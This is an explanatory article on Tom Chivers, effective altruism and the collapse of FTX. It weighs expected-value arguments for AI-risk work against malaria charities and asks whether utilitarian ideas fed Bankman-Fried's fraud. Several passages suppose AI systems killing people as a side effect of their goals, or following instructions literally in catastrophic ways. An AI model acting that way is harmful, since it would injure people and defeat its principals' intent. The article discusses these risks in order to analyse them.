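# Tom Chivers on effective altruism and the collapse of FTX

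## Who is Tom Chivers, and what tied effective altruism to FTX?

Tom Chivers is a British science journalist and author who writes mainly about statistics and scientific evidence. He has also written, as a sympathetic outsider, about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In November 2022 the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, within about a week. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and people inside and outside the movement still disagree about whether its ideas played any part in the crime.

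Chivers grew up in Oxford and earned a philosophy degree at the University of Liverpool and a master's at King's College London's Centre of Medical Law and Ethics, according to his contributor profile in The Transmitter, *Tom Chivers*. He joined the Daily Telegraph in 2007 and stayed seven years, then covered science for BuzzFeed UK from 2015 until he went freelance in 2018. He was later science editor of the online magazine UnHerd, and in February 2022 he moved to the i, a national newspaper, as Ahmed reported in *Chivers joins The i Paper as science writer* (2022). The Royal Statistical Society gave him its prize for statistical excellence in journalism in 2018 and 2020.

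By the time FTX fell, Chivers had moved again, to the news company Semafor. *Semafor news site makes its debut, intent on reinventing news* (Bauder, 2022) reports that two American media executives founded the company with $25 million from investors and launched its website on 18 October 2022. Chivers fronted its daily newsletter, Flagship. His name heads the edition of 9 November 2022, *A red ripple*, which reported that FTX was looking for a buyer. The same item disclosed that Bankman-Fried was an investor in Semafor, and so held a stake in the company Chivers worked for. Four journalists signed the edition, so its unsigned items cannot safely be attributed to Chivers.

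Chivers comes up in arguments about effective altruism and AI because of his first book, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). It is about the rationalists, a mostly online community that overlaps with effective altruism, is devoted to better reasoning, and worried early about the risk from AI. The title shortens a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the community's main website, LessWrong. He meant that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for the atoms in their bodies. The publisher reissued the book in 2021 as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. The two titles are the same book, according to Chivers' own website, *Tom Chivers*, although his literary agency's page, Janklow & Nesbit UK's *Tom Chivers*, lists them as two books. He wrote *How to Read Numbers* (2021), on statistics in the news, with his cousin David Chivers. *Everything Is Predictable*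 (2024) explains Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, which rationalists treat as a model of good thinking.

On 24 July 2023, Chivers and the psychologist Stuart Ritchie, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, began *The Studies Show*, a weekly podcast about scientific controversies. They renamed it *Science Fictions* in September 2025. The podcast started eight months after FTX failed, and Chivers's 2019 book appeared three years before the failure, so the date of anything he said about effective altruism needs checking before anyone reads it as a comment on the scandal.

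### From the drowning child to the far future

Effective altruism's moral starting point comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that you should wade in, even though it will ruin your clothes. Singer drew from this the general principle that if you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it. He then argued that distance makes no moral difference, so a child dying of a preventable disease on another continent has the same claim on you as the child in the pond. The price of the clothes, sent to the right charity, could help that child.

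In 2007 two former hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to work out which charities people should give to. GiveWell examines the evidence for a programme, such as trials of insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria, and estimates how much good a further donation would do. It has estimated that its top charities can avert a death at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Many other charities achieve far less per dollar or have never measured what they achieve, so by this reasoning the choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift.

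At Oxford, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill built institutions around the same idea. In 2009 they launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income, and they later founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, which became the movement's main organisation. MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers service named after the number of hours in an average working life. The movement was still small in September 2022, when Quartz put its inner circle at roughly 10,000 people, up from 100 in 2009.

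Earning to give, the idea that links the movement to Bankman-Fried, came from its careers advice. It means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. The argument is that if a capable graduate turns down a job at a charity, another will usually fill it, so the charity loses little. But a banker who gives away half of a large salary can pay for several charity workers whom nobody would otherwise have employed, and whoever would have taken the banking job instead would probably have given much less. MacAskill and 80,000 Hours promoted the idea in the movement's early years but later put less weight on it, as a lack of money came to seem less pressing than other shortages, such as a lack of researchers.

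Choices of this kind involve uncertain results, and effective altruists often compare them by expected value: the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that the economist Tyler Cowen put to Bankman-Fried in a 2022 interview, which *What Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall means for effective altruism* (2022) recounts, works as an example. With a probability of 51%, the number of worlds in existence doubles. With a probability of 49%, everything disappears. Count the present world as worth 1. Declining the bet keeps that 1 for certain. Accepting it has an expected value of

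0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02,

which is slightly more. A person who is risk neutral, meaning one who chooses by expected value alone, however likely the worst outcome is, accepts. Cowen then observed that he could keep repeating the offer. After ten acceptances in a row the expected value has risen to about 1.22, yet the chance that anything at all still exists is 0.51 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.12%. The whole of the expected value comes from that roughly one-in-840 chance of ending up with 1,024 worlds.

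Expected value is also behind the movement's turn toward the far future. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its defenders hold that people living centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that some actions today could affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. Anyone who accepts all of this will care a great deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, because even a small reduction in that risk has a very large expected value when multiplied by so many possible lives. The weak point of the argument is that nobody can measure the size of that reduction the way a trial measures the effect of a bed net.

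In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about one in six, with AI the largest single source of risk at about one in ten. These were his considered guesses, and they fitted what the rationalists had argued for more than a decade. AI safety, the work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction, grew into one of the movement's main causes. GiveWell's charities still received large sums for global health. By 2022, when MacAskill published his longtermist book *What We Owe the Future*, effective altruism included both donors who bought malaria nets and researchers who studied AI systems that did not yet exist.

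### Bankman-Fried, Alameda and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was in his third year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met MacAskill, as Tiku recounted in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* (2022). The movement was then urging bright students at elite universities to take well-paid jobs in finance, and MacAskill made the case for earning to give. Bankman-Fried took the advice and joined Jane Street, a trading firm in New York, where he gave away about half of his salary, mostly to animal causes. After briefly working as director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism, he founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017.

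Alameda made its first profits because Bitcoin sold for more in Japan than in the United States. A trader who bought in the United States, sold in Japan and moved the money through the banks fast enough made a gain on each round. Burja, in *What the collapse of FTX means for effective altruism*, traces the Japanese contacts and the capital for these trades to Bankman-Fried's friends in the movement. Nishad Singh, later FTX's director of engineering, said of Alameda's beginnings that "all the employees, all the funding—everything was EA to start with."

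The partnership soon split. Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had helped found Alameda, resigned with other colleagues in April 2018. She later wrote on Twitter that this was partly because of concerns about risk management and business ethics. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) reports that the Centre's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda in 2018 and took no action. Its account of their discussions relies on one unnamed person. Bankman-Fried stayed on the board of the Centre's American subsidiary until 2019.

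In 2019 Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies. He now controlled both an exchange that held customers' deposits and a trading firm that needed capital. FTX became the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. It advertised during the Super Bowl and hired celebrities such as the quarterback Tom Brady to endorse it. Bankman-Fried testified before Congress and gave $5.2 million to a committee supporting Joe Biden's 2020 presidential campaign. He had promised to give away most of his fortune, estimates of which had reached $26 billion by spring 2022, according to Quartz.

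The FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, was the main channel for Bankman-Fried's longtermist giving. It paid for projects meant to protect humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety, and MacAskill served as an unpaid adviser. Published figures differ because they count different things. Semafor reported that the fund had pledged to award $100 million. Burja puts the grants it committed in 2022 at more than $160 million, with tens of millions going to effective altruist organisations. The wider FTX Foundation claimed in October 2022 to have given away $140 million. Some of the $160 million in committed grants never reached the people who were expecting it. The commitments came to about 0.6% of Bankman-Fried's estimated fortune that spring, but this was a lot of money for a young field with few large donors, and many recipients had hired staff or left jobs relying on it.

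### The collapse and the criminal case

FTX issued its own token, FTT, and the rival exchange Binance held a large amount of it. In early November 2022 Binance said it would sell. The price of FTT crashed, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, which FTX could not pay out in full. Binance agreed to buy the company and then backed out. Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth fell by 94% in a single day, to about $1 billion. The Flagship edition of 9 November already reported worries about a funding shortfall in effective altruism.

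Semafor's *Crypto's would-be hero plunges toward zero* (2022) reported that on 10 November people familiar with the matter put the hole in FTX's accounts at between $8 billion and $10 billion. Bankman-Fried publicly apologised that day and said he had badly misjudged the risk in the business. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same day, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, according to *EA and LW forums weekly summary* (2022). John J. Ray III, FTX's new chief executive, said in a court filing that he had never "seen such a complete failure of corporate controls."

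Prosecutors argued that Bankman-Fried had told customers their money was safe while he moved it to Alameda and spent it. Bad controls and a misjudged risk alone would not have been crimes. A federal appeals court later said that his purchases included property, political contributions and investments, and found that he had falsified business records to hide the transactions. It wrote that he had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank" (quoted in Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026).

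A New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, and said that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand. The judge refused to give him credit for money that customers and investors might recover. Later that year a bankruptcy court approved a plan to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts as of November 2022, with interest. Customers who had held bitcoin missed the large rise in its price after that date.

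Bankman-Fried's appeal centred on the possibility of repayment. He argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. The appeals court rejected this argument on 12 June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) explains that, under Supreme Court precedent, a person commits fraud by using an important falsehood to obtain someone's money, whether or not he intends the victim to end up poorer. In the court's view, the fraud on customers was complete as soon as their money went to Alameda, even if he firmly believed he could return it.

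In the week of the ruling, Bankman-Fried was already seeking a pardon from President Donald Trump, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this type, and whether the Constitution permits so large a forfeiture, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. No ruling on the petition had been reported by early December 2026, and his conviction and 25-year sentence stand.

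## What does Chivers defend in effective altruism, from malaria nets to AI risk?

In March 2021, twenty months before FTX failed, Chivers spent parts of two days answering questions on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. When a reader asked which problems effective altruists should think about more, he said they knew better than he did, because he gets swept along by whatever British journalists are arguing about on Twitter that day. He said the movement's value was that "you run the numbers and continue to care about it". After the news has moved on, effective altruists still tell people that donating to fight malaria would probably do the most good.

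A single murder in Britain gets many times the coverage of the 1,000 people who die of malaria every day, Chivers wrote, although he thought the murder "objectively less important". His figure was low. GiveWell puts malaria deaths at around 600,000 a year, or more than 1,600 a day, and about 70% of them are African children under five. Chivers did not think newspapers could fix the imbalance, because a paper that led with malaria every morning would lose its readers to a rival that led with celebrities. In his view, effective altruists focus consistently on deaths that the press mostly cannot cover.

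He would not call himself an effective altruist, though. He said he was on the edge of the community, not in it, and did not think he gave enough to deserve the name. He had a small monthly direct debit to GiveWell and promised to double it when the session ended.

### From deworming pills to AI

Chivers told the forum that he had already tried to explain AI risk to ordinary readers by starting from ordinary charity, and he linked to an example. It was most likely his UnHerd article of 19 August 2020, in which he moves in three steps from the threadworms that British children pick up at school to human extinction (Chivers, 2020).

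The first step is to compare charities by what they achieve for the money. Chivers borrows an example from Giving What We Can: training one guide dog costs about $50,000, and an operation for trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, costs about $1,000, so the price of one dog could treat 50 people. This comparison overstates the benefit of surgery, which mostly prevents further damage and restores little lost sight. He also cites GiveWell's estimate at the time that about $2,300 spent on insecticide-treated bed nets would save one child's life. GiveWell's more recent range is $3,500 to $5,500. Lewars reported in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* (2026) that the grant, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, should pay for 92 million nets and avert 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death averted.

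The second step is about deworming, a form of charity that may not work at all. In the late 1990s the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied 75 schools in Kenya and gave a deworming drug to every child in 50 of them, at $3.50 per pupil. Absences fell by a quarter, and a decade later the treated children earned about 15% more than the others. Two epidemiologists later reanalysed the data, found coding errors and missing information, and concluded that one of the main findings, a benefit to neighbouring schools, disappeared. A review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, found little sign that mass deworming helps.

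GiveWell recommended deworming anyway. According to Chivers, it assumed that the benefit was 100 times smaller than Miguel and Kremer had claimed and still found the programme worth paying for. A simplified example with an invented wage shows how this is possible. If an untreated pupil would earn $1,000 a year for 40 years, a 15% rise is worth $6,000 over a working life. One hundredth of that is $60, about 17 times the cost of the treatment. The expected value is the same whether the drug certainly has a hundredth of the reported effect or has a 1% chance of the full effect and a 99% chance of none, though in the second case the donor is paying for something that will probably fail.

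Chivers thought most people would accept the reasoning up to this point. He did mention one way the calculation could be wrong, which is that mass treatment might breed worms that resist the drug, and the programme could then do net harm. Deworming has since dropped off GiveWell's list of top charities. In November 2025 the list had four programmes: two against malaria, one that supplies vitamin A, and one that pays families to have their children vaccinated.

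The third step applies the same arithmetic to extinction. Chivers takes his figure for what is at stake from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculated that 10^58 people could live in the future if humanity survives and spreads through the universe. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that Bostrom is right, and that some project would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected number of lives saved is

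10^58 × 10^−9 × 10^−3 = 10^46.

A billion dollars spent on nets at $2,300 a life would save about 435,000 people. The AI project would save more than 10^40 times as many in expectation, and it would still save more if every probability in the sum were a million times smaller. Bostrom's total includes minds that run on computers. His figure for biological humans alone is about 10^35, which leaves 10^23 expected lives, far more than the nets would save.

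This is why, Chivers wrote, large parts of the movement think the best use of money is to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. He admired people who follow an argument even to a strange or uncomfortable conclusion. His own instinct was that "concern about existential risk is pretty sensible", and he noted that most effective altruism still focused on causes like malaria nets.

The calculation only works if there is some reason to think AI could kill everyone, and Chivers had given one in March 2020, when he reviewed Ord's *The Precipice* for the Spectator. *How close is humanity to destroying itself?* (2020) describes the worry that a very capable system will go wrong as computers already do, by following the letter of an instruction and missing its purpose. Chivers reported that researchers in the field put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 20. He praised the book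 warmly but found Ord's proposals for action "woolly" in places.

Chivers is also less careful in the review than Ord, whose book he praises. He opens by telling as fact the story of an American officer on Okinawa who refused an order to launch nuclear missiles during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A reply on the EA Forum, *My review of Tom Chivers’ review of Toby Ord’s The Precipice*, pointed out that other men who said they had served at the bases dispute the story, and that Ord had warned readers not to rely on it.

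### Small probabilities and vast stakes

People who care only about those alive today can do a smaller version of the calculation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers did so in October 2026, when he explained why he had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. He said he had joined because he did not know how worried to be.

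Comparing this version with nets shows where the difficulty lies. At $4,100 a death, $1 million spent on nets saves about 240 people. To match that by protecting the 8.2 billion people now alive, a $1 million grant for AI safety must lower the probability of extinction by

240 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00000003,

or about 3 in 100 million. That sounds like an easy target, and defenders of AI safety work often find it persuasive for that reason. But someone who says that a grant lowers the risk by 30 in 100 million and someone who says it lowers the risk by nothing have no experiment that would settle the matter, and the decision depends entirely on which of them is right. Once the 10^58 future lives go into the sum, even a guess far below 3 in 100 million is enough to beat the nets.

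Chivers has said that the case for working on existential risk bothers him. In an interview published in 2021, he called it legitimate if you follow the maths, but said it reminded him of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to compel an absurd choice. The name plays on Pascal's wager, the argument that it is worth believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. In the thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return it tomorrow with ten times as much money inside. When you refuse, the stranger raises the offer to a billion or a trillion times as much.

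If the wallet holds £50 and you put the chance that the stranger is honest at one in a million, the first offer has an expected value of £500 × 0.000001, or a twentieth of a penny. Keeping the £50 is plainly better. If the stranger offers a billion times what the wallet holds, the expected value is £50 billion × 0.000001, or £50,000. By expected value alone, you should now hand over the wallet, although you have learned nothing new about the stranger. For any probability above zero, the stranger can promise a sum large enough to give this result.

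People find this troubling because the argument depends entirely on the size of the promise and not on any evidence. The obvious fixes have their own problems. You could ignore any probability below some cut-off, but the cut-off would be arbitrary, and many small risks ignored separately can add up to a large one. You could say that a promise becomes less believable as fast as it grows, which stops the mugger but is hard to justify for every case. Or you could limit how much any outcome can matter, but then additional lives would count for almost nothing beyond some point.

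The chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny on the estimates Chivers was working from. Ord's was one in ten for this century, and nobody would call it Pascal's mugging to take a one-in-ten danger seriously. But the chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe may well be minute, and Chivers' worry that AI safety is a case of Pascal's mugging applies much more strongly to that chance.

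Chivers defended the argument that leads from malaria nets to AI risk, but he gave his own money to GiveWell. He told the interviewer that it was good for some people to work on existential risk, and that he was happy for his money to pay for malaria and deworming programmes. He doubted that a donation of his size would make any difference to a large research institute, whereas he knew that it would against malaria.

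Chivers sounded more comfortable with the AI end of the argument in *Are you a wamb or a nerd?*, an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast released on 13 January 2022. He told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that each step in the case for worrying is easy to accept on its own: computers follow instructions literally; AI is getting more powerful and will run important things; and artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking, will probably arrive in his lifetime or his children's. People accept all of this, he said, but refuse the conclusion because it sounds like the plot of *The Terminator*. He allowed that such systems might turn out to be no problem, for some reason nobody has foreseen, or might need only a bit of fixing. But he still wanted some clever people thinking about it, because a society where nobody follows odd arguments to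 the end will miss some large dangers.

This is a much weaker claim than the one the 10^58 figure supports. It justifies paying for a field of research but does little to show whether AI should come before malaria. Chivers was also speaking as a friend, since he said that writing his book had brought rationalists and effective altruists into his social circle. Before the book came out, one rationalist had warned others that it would be a hatchet job. The blogger Scott Alexander bet him $1,000, payable to charity, that it would not be, and won.

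### Weirdness points

Another reader in the 2021 forum session asked how nervous effective altruists should be about raising AI risk in public. Chivers answered in terms of weirdness points, the limited amount of oddity an audience will tolerate before it stops taking a speaker seriously. Social psychologists call a similar idea idiosyncrasy credits. He said that talking about AI uses up far more of these points than talking about deworming, so a speaker can bring it up less often before becoming "the weird AI-obsessed guy". Speakers can use fewer points, he suggested, by showing that the reasoning is the same as it was for bed nets, as he had tried to do in his article.

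He also warned against leaving AI out altogether. Effective altruists who pretended not to worry about it would look as if they were "doing a scientology" and hiding their stranger beliefs behind a friendly front. The reader had also asked whether the organisers of a big sponsored event should include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, among the three charities they recommend to the public. Chivers said he really liked MIRI but would leave it off, because newcomers would already find it strange enough to hear that a gift to Cancer Research UK does far less good than one to a charity fighting infectious disease in Africa.

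The two pieces of advice are in tension. People who hear about malaria first and AI later may feel lured in, which is the suspicion Chivers wanted to avoid. His answer works only if the AI part is easy to find and the people presenting the charities discuss it frankly when asked.

The advice has since become hard to follow. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to Forlini in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). The following month Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complained that a movement that had funded bed nets was now famous for saying that AI will kill everyone. She said many of its members do not share that view, including some who work on AI safety, and she credited the movement, through GiveWell, with saving about 340,000 lives.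 A newcomer today has quite possibly heard about AI first and needs to be told about the malaria nets.

### Do the recommended charities also do harm?

Chivers starts with charities that everyone is supposed to agree about and moves from there to AI. In March 2024, the week Bankman-Fried was sentenced, the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar attacked that starting point in an essay for WIRED, objecting that the charities GiveWell recommends also do harm. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, summarised Wenar's examples in a post that Longterm Wiki's *Leif Wenar's Criticisms of Effective Altruism* preserves. People have used insecticide-treated nets for fishing, which can deplete the fish stocks they live on. Bandits have killed people guarding the cash that one charity hands out to encourage vaccination. Wenar complained that evaluators do not mention such harms on the front pages of their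 websites and sometimes leave them out of their calculations.

Wenar also objected that nobody can be sure which effects a programme will have, and that evaluators have had to withdraw recommendations. The philosopher Alice Crary made a related point that October. Crary (2024) said aid workers knew long before effective altruism existed that a successful randomised trial does not guarantee that a programme will work in ordinary life.

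Pettigrew replied that neither objection is a reason to stop giving. Most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so donors who help only where they can see the results will abandon the people who suffer most. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, thought this reply succeeded within its limits and that effective altruism remained an imperfect tool for relieving terrible suffering. MacAskill had argued similarly in the earlier *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* that another critic, Larry Temkin, had too little evidence for his worries about aid to support his conclusions.

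In *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people*, the economist John Quiggin (John Q, 2024) replied to Wenar by supposing that all the aid since the end of colonial rule, nearly $1 trillion, had raised African life expectancy by one year and done nothing else. That would be at least a billion extra years of life, at about $1,000 each. Buying the same gain through medicine in rich countries would cost at least $50 trillion. Quiggin had first treated fishing with bed nets as a far-fetched example. He corrected himself when a reader sent him evidence that it happens, but he still thought it trivial compared with the lives that malaria programmes save.

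The figures for the Congo grant support Chivers. GiveWell expects 92 million nets to avert 67,000 deaths, or one death for about every 1,400 nets. To cancel that benefit, the nets would have to cause one death for every 1,400 handed out, and fishing with them in a few villages does not cause nearly that many. Harms of the kind Wenar describes belong in the calculation, and an evaluator who leaves them out deserves the criticism, but they are very unlikely to outweigh the benefit.

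Some of Wenar's readers thought he had never claimed otherwise. One replied to John Q by quoting a passage in which Wenar denies that "aid doesn't work" and compares aid to medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs with known side effects but should not tell patients there are none. Others thought Pettigrew had missed Wenar's main concern, giving poor people more power over the projects meant to help them. Schliesser added an objection that correcting GiveWell's figures would not answer. South Korea went from poverty to wealth within a generation, and foreign charity was not an important cause. If better institutions and freer trade do more for the poor than donations, a movement that only compares charities with one another overlooks better options.

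Wenar wrote about aid, but his complaint about uncounted harms is a stronger objection to Chivers' case for work on AI risk. A grant for AI safety might lower the risk of extinction by 3 in 100 million or raise it by as much, for instance by helping a company build more powerful systems sooner, and the donor could not tell which. Schliesser, who blogs as nescio13, raised this in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* on 29 November 2026. He had just read a newspaper interview with MacAskill that treated Anthropic's stock-market flotation as a triumph for effective altruism because of the charitable money it would release. He noted that the interviewer never asked how far the movement was also responsible for bringing a mass extinction closer. If it has brought one closer, the same enormous numbers that make AI safety look like the best cause in the world count against the movement.

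## What did Chivers say about the collapse, and does the fraud count against the ideas?

There is no known article, column or broadcast in which Chivers gives his opinion of FTX's collapse. There is also no known comment by him on Bankman-Fried's trial in autumn 2023, or on the crisis that November at the AI company OpenAI, whose board included people with ties to effective altruism. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Chivers wrote for several outlets in those years and may well have commented somewhere, but what he wrote before the fraud was exposed cannot show what he thought of it.

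He did keep discussing the movement's ideas. On 12 September 2023, he and Stuart Ritchie released an episode of their podcast, Science Fictions, on charities that give cash directly to poor people. The description mentions that many effective altruists are big fans of such charities, and raises the question of whether recent criticism of some well-known studies casts doubt on the whole idea. The notes begin with a comparison of the costs of a guide dog and an operation to save someone's sight, the example Chivers had used in his 2020 article.

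A week later Ritchie played the sceptic and questioned Chivers about the arguments that AI could wipe out humanity. The episode notes link to Chivers' first book, a survey of AI researchers, and two opposing pieces, including a *Nature* editorial that calls worry about AI doomsday a distraction. So ten months after FTX failed, Chivers was still willing to defend the AI argument in public. On 17 October, while Bankman-Fried was on trial in New York, the podcast covered scientific fraud. The notes for that episode include cases from physics, surgery and cloning research, but none from finance.

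### Did the ideas cause the fraud?

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is now one of the movement's harshest critics, thinks the connection is obvious. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) writes that effective altruism "produced" Bankman-Fried, and traces this to his lunch with MacAskill in 2012. The movement did give Bankman-Fried a career plan, and later much of Alameda's first staff and capital. But when he met MacAskill, he was already a utilitarian who judged actions only by how much well-being they produce.

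Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk is the best evidence that his ideas made him dangerous. Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet that would either double the world or destroy it. After ten rounds, the expected value is up 22%, but the chance that anything survives is 0.12%. Bankman-Fried "ummed and ahhed" over the offer, according to *What Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall means for effective altruism*, but he did not turn it down. When Cowen said that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

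Investors call themselves risk neutral about particular trades, but few of them would stake everything they own again and again. Many gamblers and traders use the Kelly criterion, a formula from 1956 for the share of your money to stake if you want it to grow as fast as possible over many rounds. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the share is

0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02,

or 2%. Someone who stakes 2% each time and loses ten times in a row still has 82% of the money. The price of this safety is a low expected gain, about 0.4% over ten rounds. Risk neutrality favours the 22%, and accepts a 99.9% chance of ending with nothing.

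Bankman-Fried explained on Twitter in December 2020 that he would bet several times more than Kelly recommends, because he meant to give the money away. The idea behind this is reasonable. A second million dollars adds much less to one person's comfort than the first did, but a second million spent on bed nets saves nearly as many lives as the first. If one donor among thousands goes broke, the charities lose little, but if a donor who supplies a large share of a young field's money goes broke, the field's staff lose their jobs.

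Cowen's bet also leaves out the feature that made Bankman-Fried's conduct criminal, which is that he used other people's money. Suppose, with invented odds, that a trader secretly stakes $8 billion of customers' deposits on an even-money bet that he has a 51% chance of winning, and intends to give any profit to charity. In billions of dollars, the expected gain is

0.51 × 8 − 0.49 × 8 = 0.16,

or $160 million. This ignores everything that follows a loss except the missing money: customers who cannot pay for their houses, charities whose grants never arrive, and donors who stop trusting the cause. If those costs come to more than about $330 million, the bet is a bad one even for someone who cares about nothing except expected value. *What effective altruism means to me*, an essay defending the movement, reaches the same conclusion without the figures and says that the fraud was not good for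 the world "even in prospect".

However, the conclusion depends on the odds. If the trader thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, the expected gain rises to $6.4 billion, and the further costs of losing would have to exceed $64 billion to cancel it. Someone who has made a fortune in three years may easily believe he has such odds. An expected-value calculation is therefore poor protection against fraud when the person tempted to commit it also chooses the numbers, which is a good reason for a rule against fraud that no calculation can override.

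The law professor Michael Dorf accused Bankman-Fried of the opposite attitude, that the ends justify the means. Justia's *Maybe Sam Bankman-Fried Is an Altruist and a Crook* (2023), published five days after the verdict, compares him with Robin Hood. It acknowledges that the comparison works only if he really intended to give away nearly everything, and that he was meanwhile living in a multi-million-dollar beachfront compound in the Bahamas.

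Testimony at the trial supported the charge. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, told the jury that Bankman-Fried did not think utilitarianism could justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal", and that the only moral rule that mattered to him was to maximise utility. Her testimony should be treated with some caution, because she had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but her account matches what he had been saying in public about risk.

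MacAskill replied that effective altruism had never endorsed this. In *A personal statement on FTX*, written in the week of the bankruptcy, he said that if those involved had deceived people and committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He could point to passages written before the collapse. *What We Owe the Future*, published that August, warns that simple calculations in favour of doing harm for the sake of good consequences are almost never right in practice. Ord's *The Precipice* tells readers not to act without integrity, however much is at stake.

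These passages show that MacAskill had stated the limit before FTX collapsed. They are weaker than a flat prohibition because "almost never" allows exceptions, and Bankman-Fried, who would bet the world on a 51% chance, might well have believed he had found one. If Ellison's account is right, he knew the usual arguments for honesty and rejected them, which removed the part of the ideas that was meant to prevent fraud.

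Bankman-Fried also gave people reason to doubt that he had believed in effective altruism at all. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) cited messages from the days after the collapse in which he agreed with a journalist that his ethics had been "mostly a front". He later said he had meant corporate public relations, not his giving. If the messages were truthful, he used effective altruism as a cover, and it can hardly have been his motive.

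The bet and Ellison's testimony together make it likely that Bankman-Fried's ideas helped him take enormous risks and perhaps excuse lying about them, but they do not show that the ideas would lead other people to steal. Very few other effective altruists have been accused of anything similar, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because hardly any of them have ever been in charge of billions of dollars belonging to strangers. Enron and Bernard Madoff also committed frauds on this scale, without any philosophy of giving.

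### What the movement's leaders missed

Dylan Matthews, a journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, blamed its culture in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022). He thought the movement was "deeply immature and myopic", and that this was the underlying problem rather than earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism. Like many movements led by young people, it distrusted established institutions and their methods. Matthews thought some of this distrust was healthy, but that too much leads to a company like FTX, with almost no financial oversight. He wanted the movement to copy the habits of older charities and avoid risk much more. The Vox section he wrote for had accepted a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation.

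Chivers's criticism would apply even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. A legal exchange can go bankrupt too, and the Future Fund's grantees would still have lost their money. An older foundation usually spreads its endowment across different investments, so one company's failure does not stop its grants. The Future Fund depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune, most of which was tied up in his own companies.

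It is harder to say whether the leaders should also have seen the fraud coming. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, by Gideon Lewis-Kraus of the New Yorker, said they had no way to know FTX would collapse but "every incentive to ignore warnings". Both parts seem right. The allegations that reached the Centre for Effective Altruism's trustees in 2018 concerned business practices at Alameda. FTX did not exist until the following year, so nobody could have warned them then that Bankman-Fried was taking FTX customers' deposits. Professional investors, who could ask to see the accounts, also missed the fraud.

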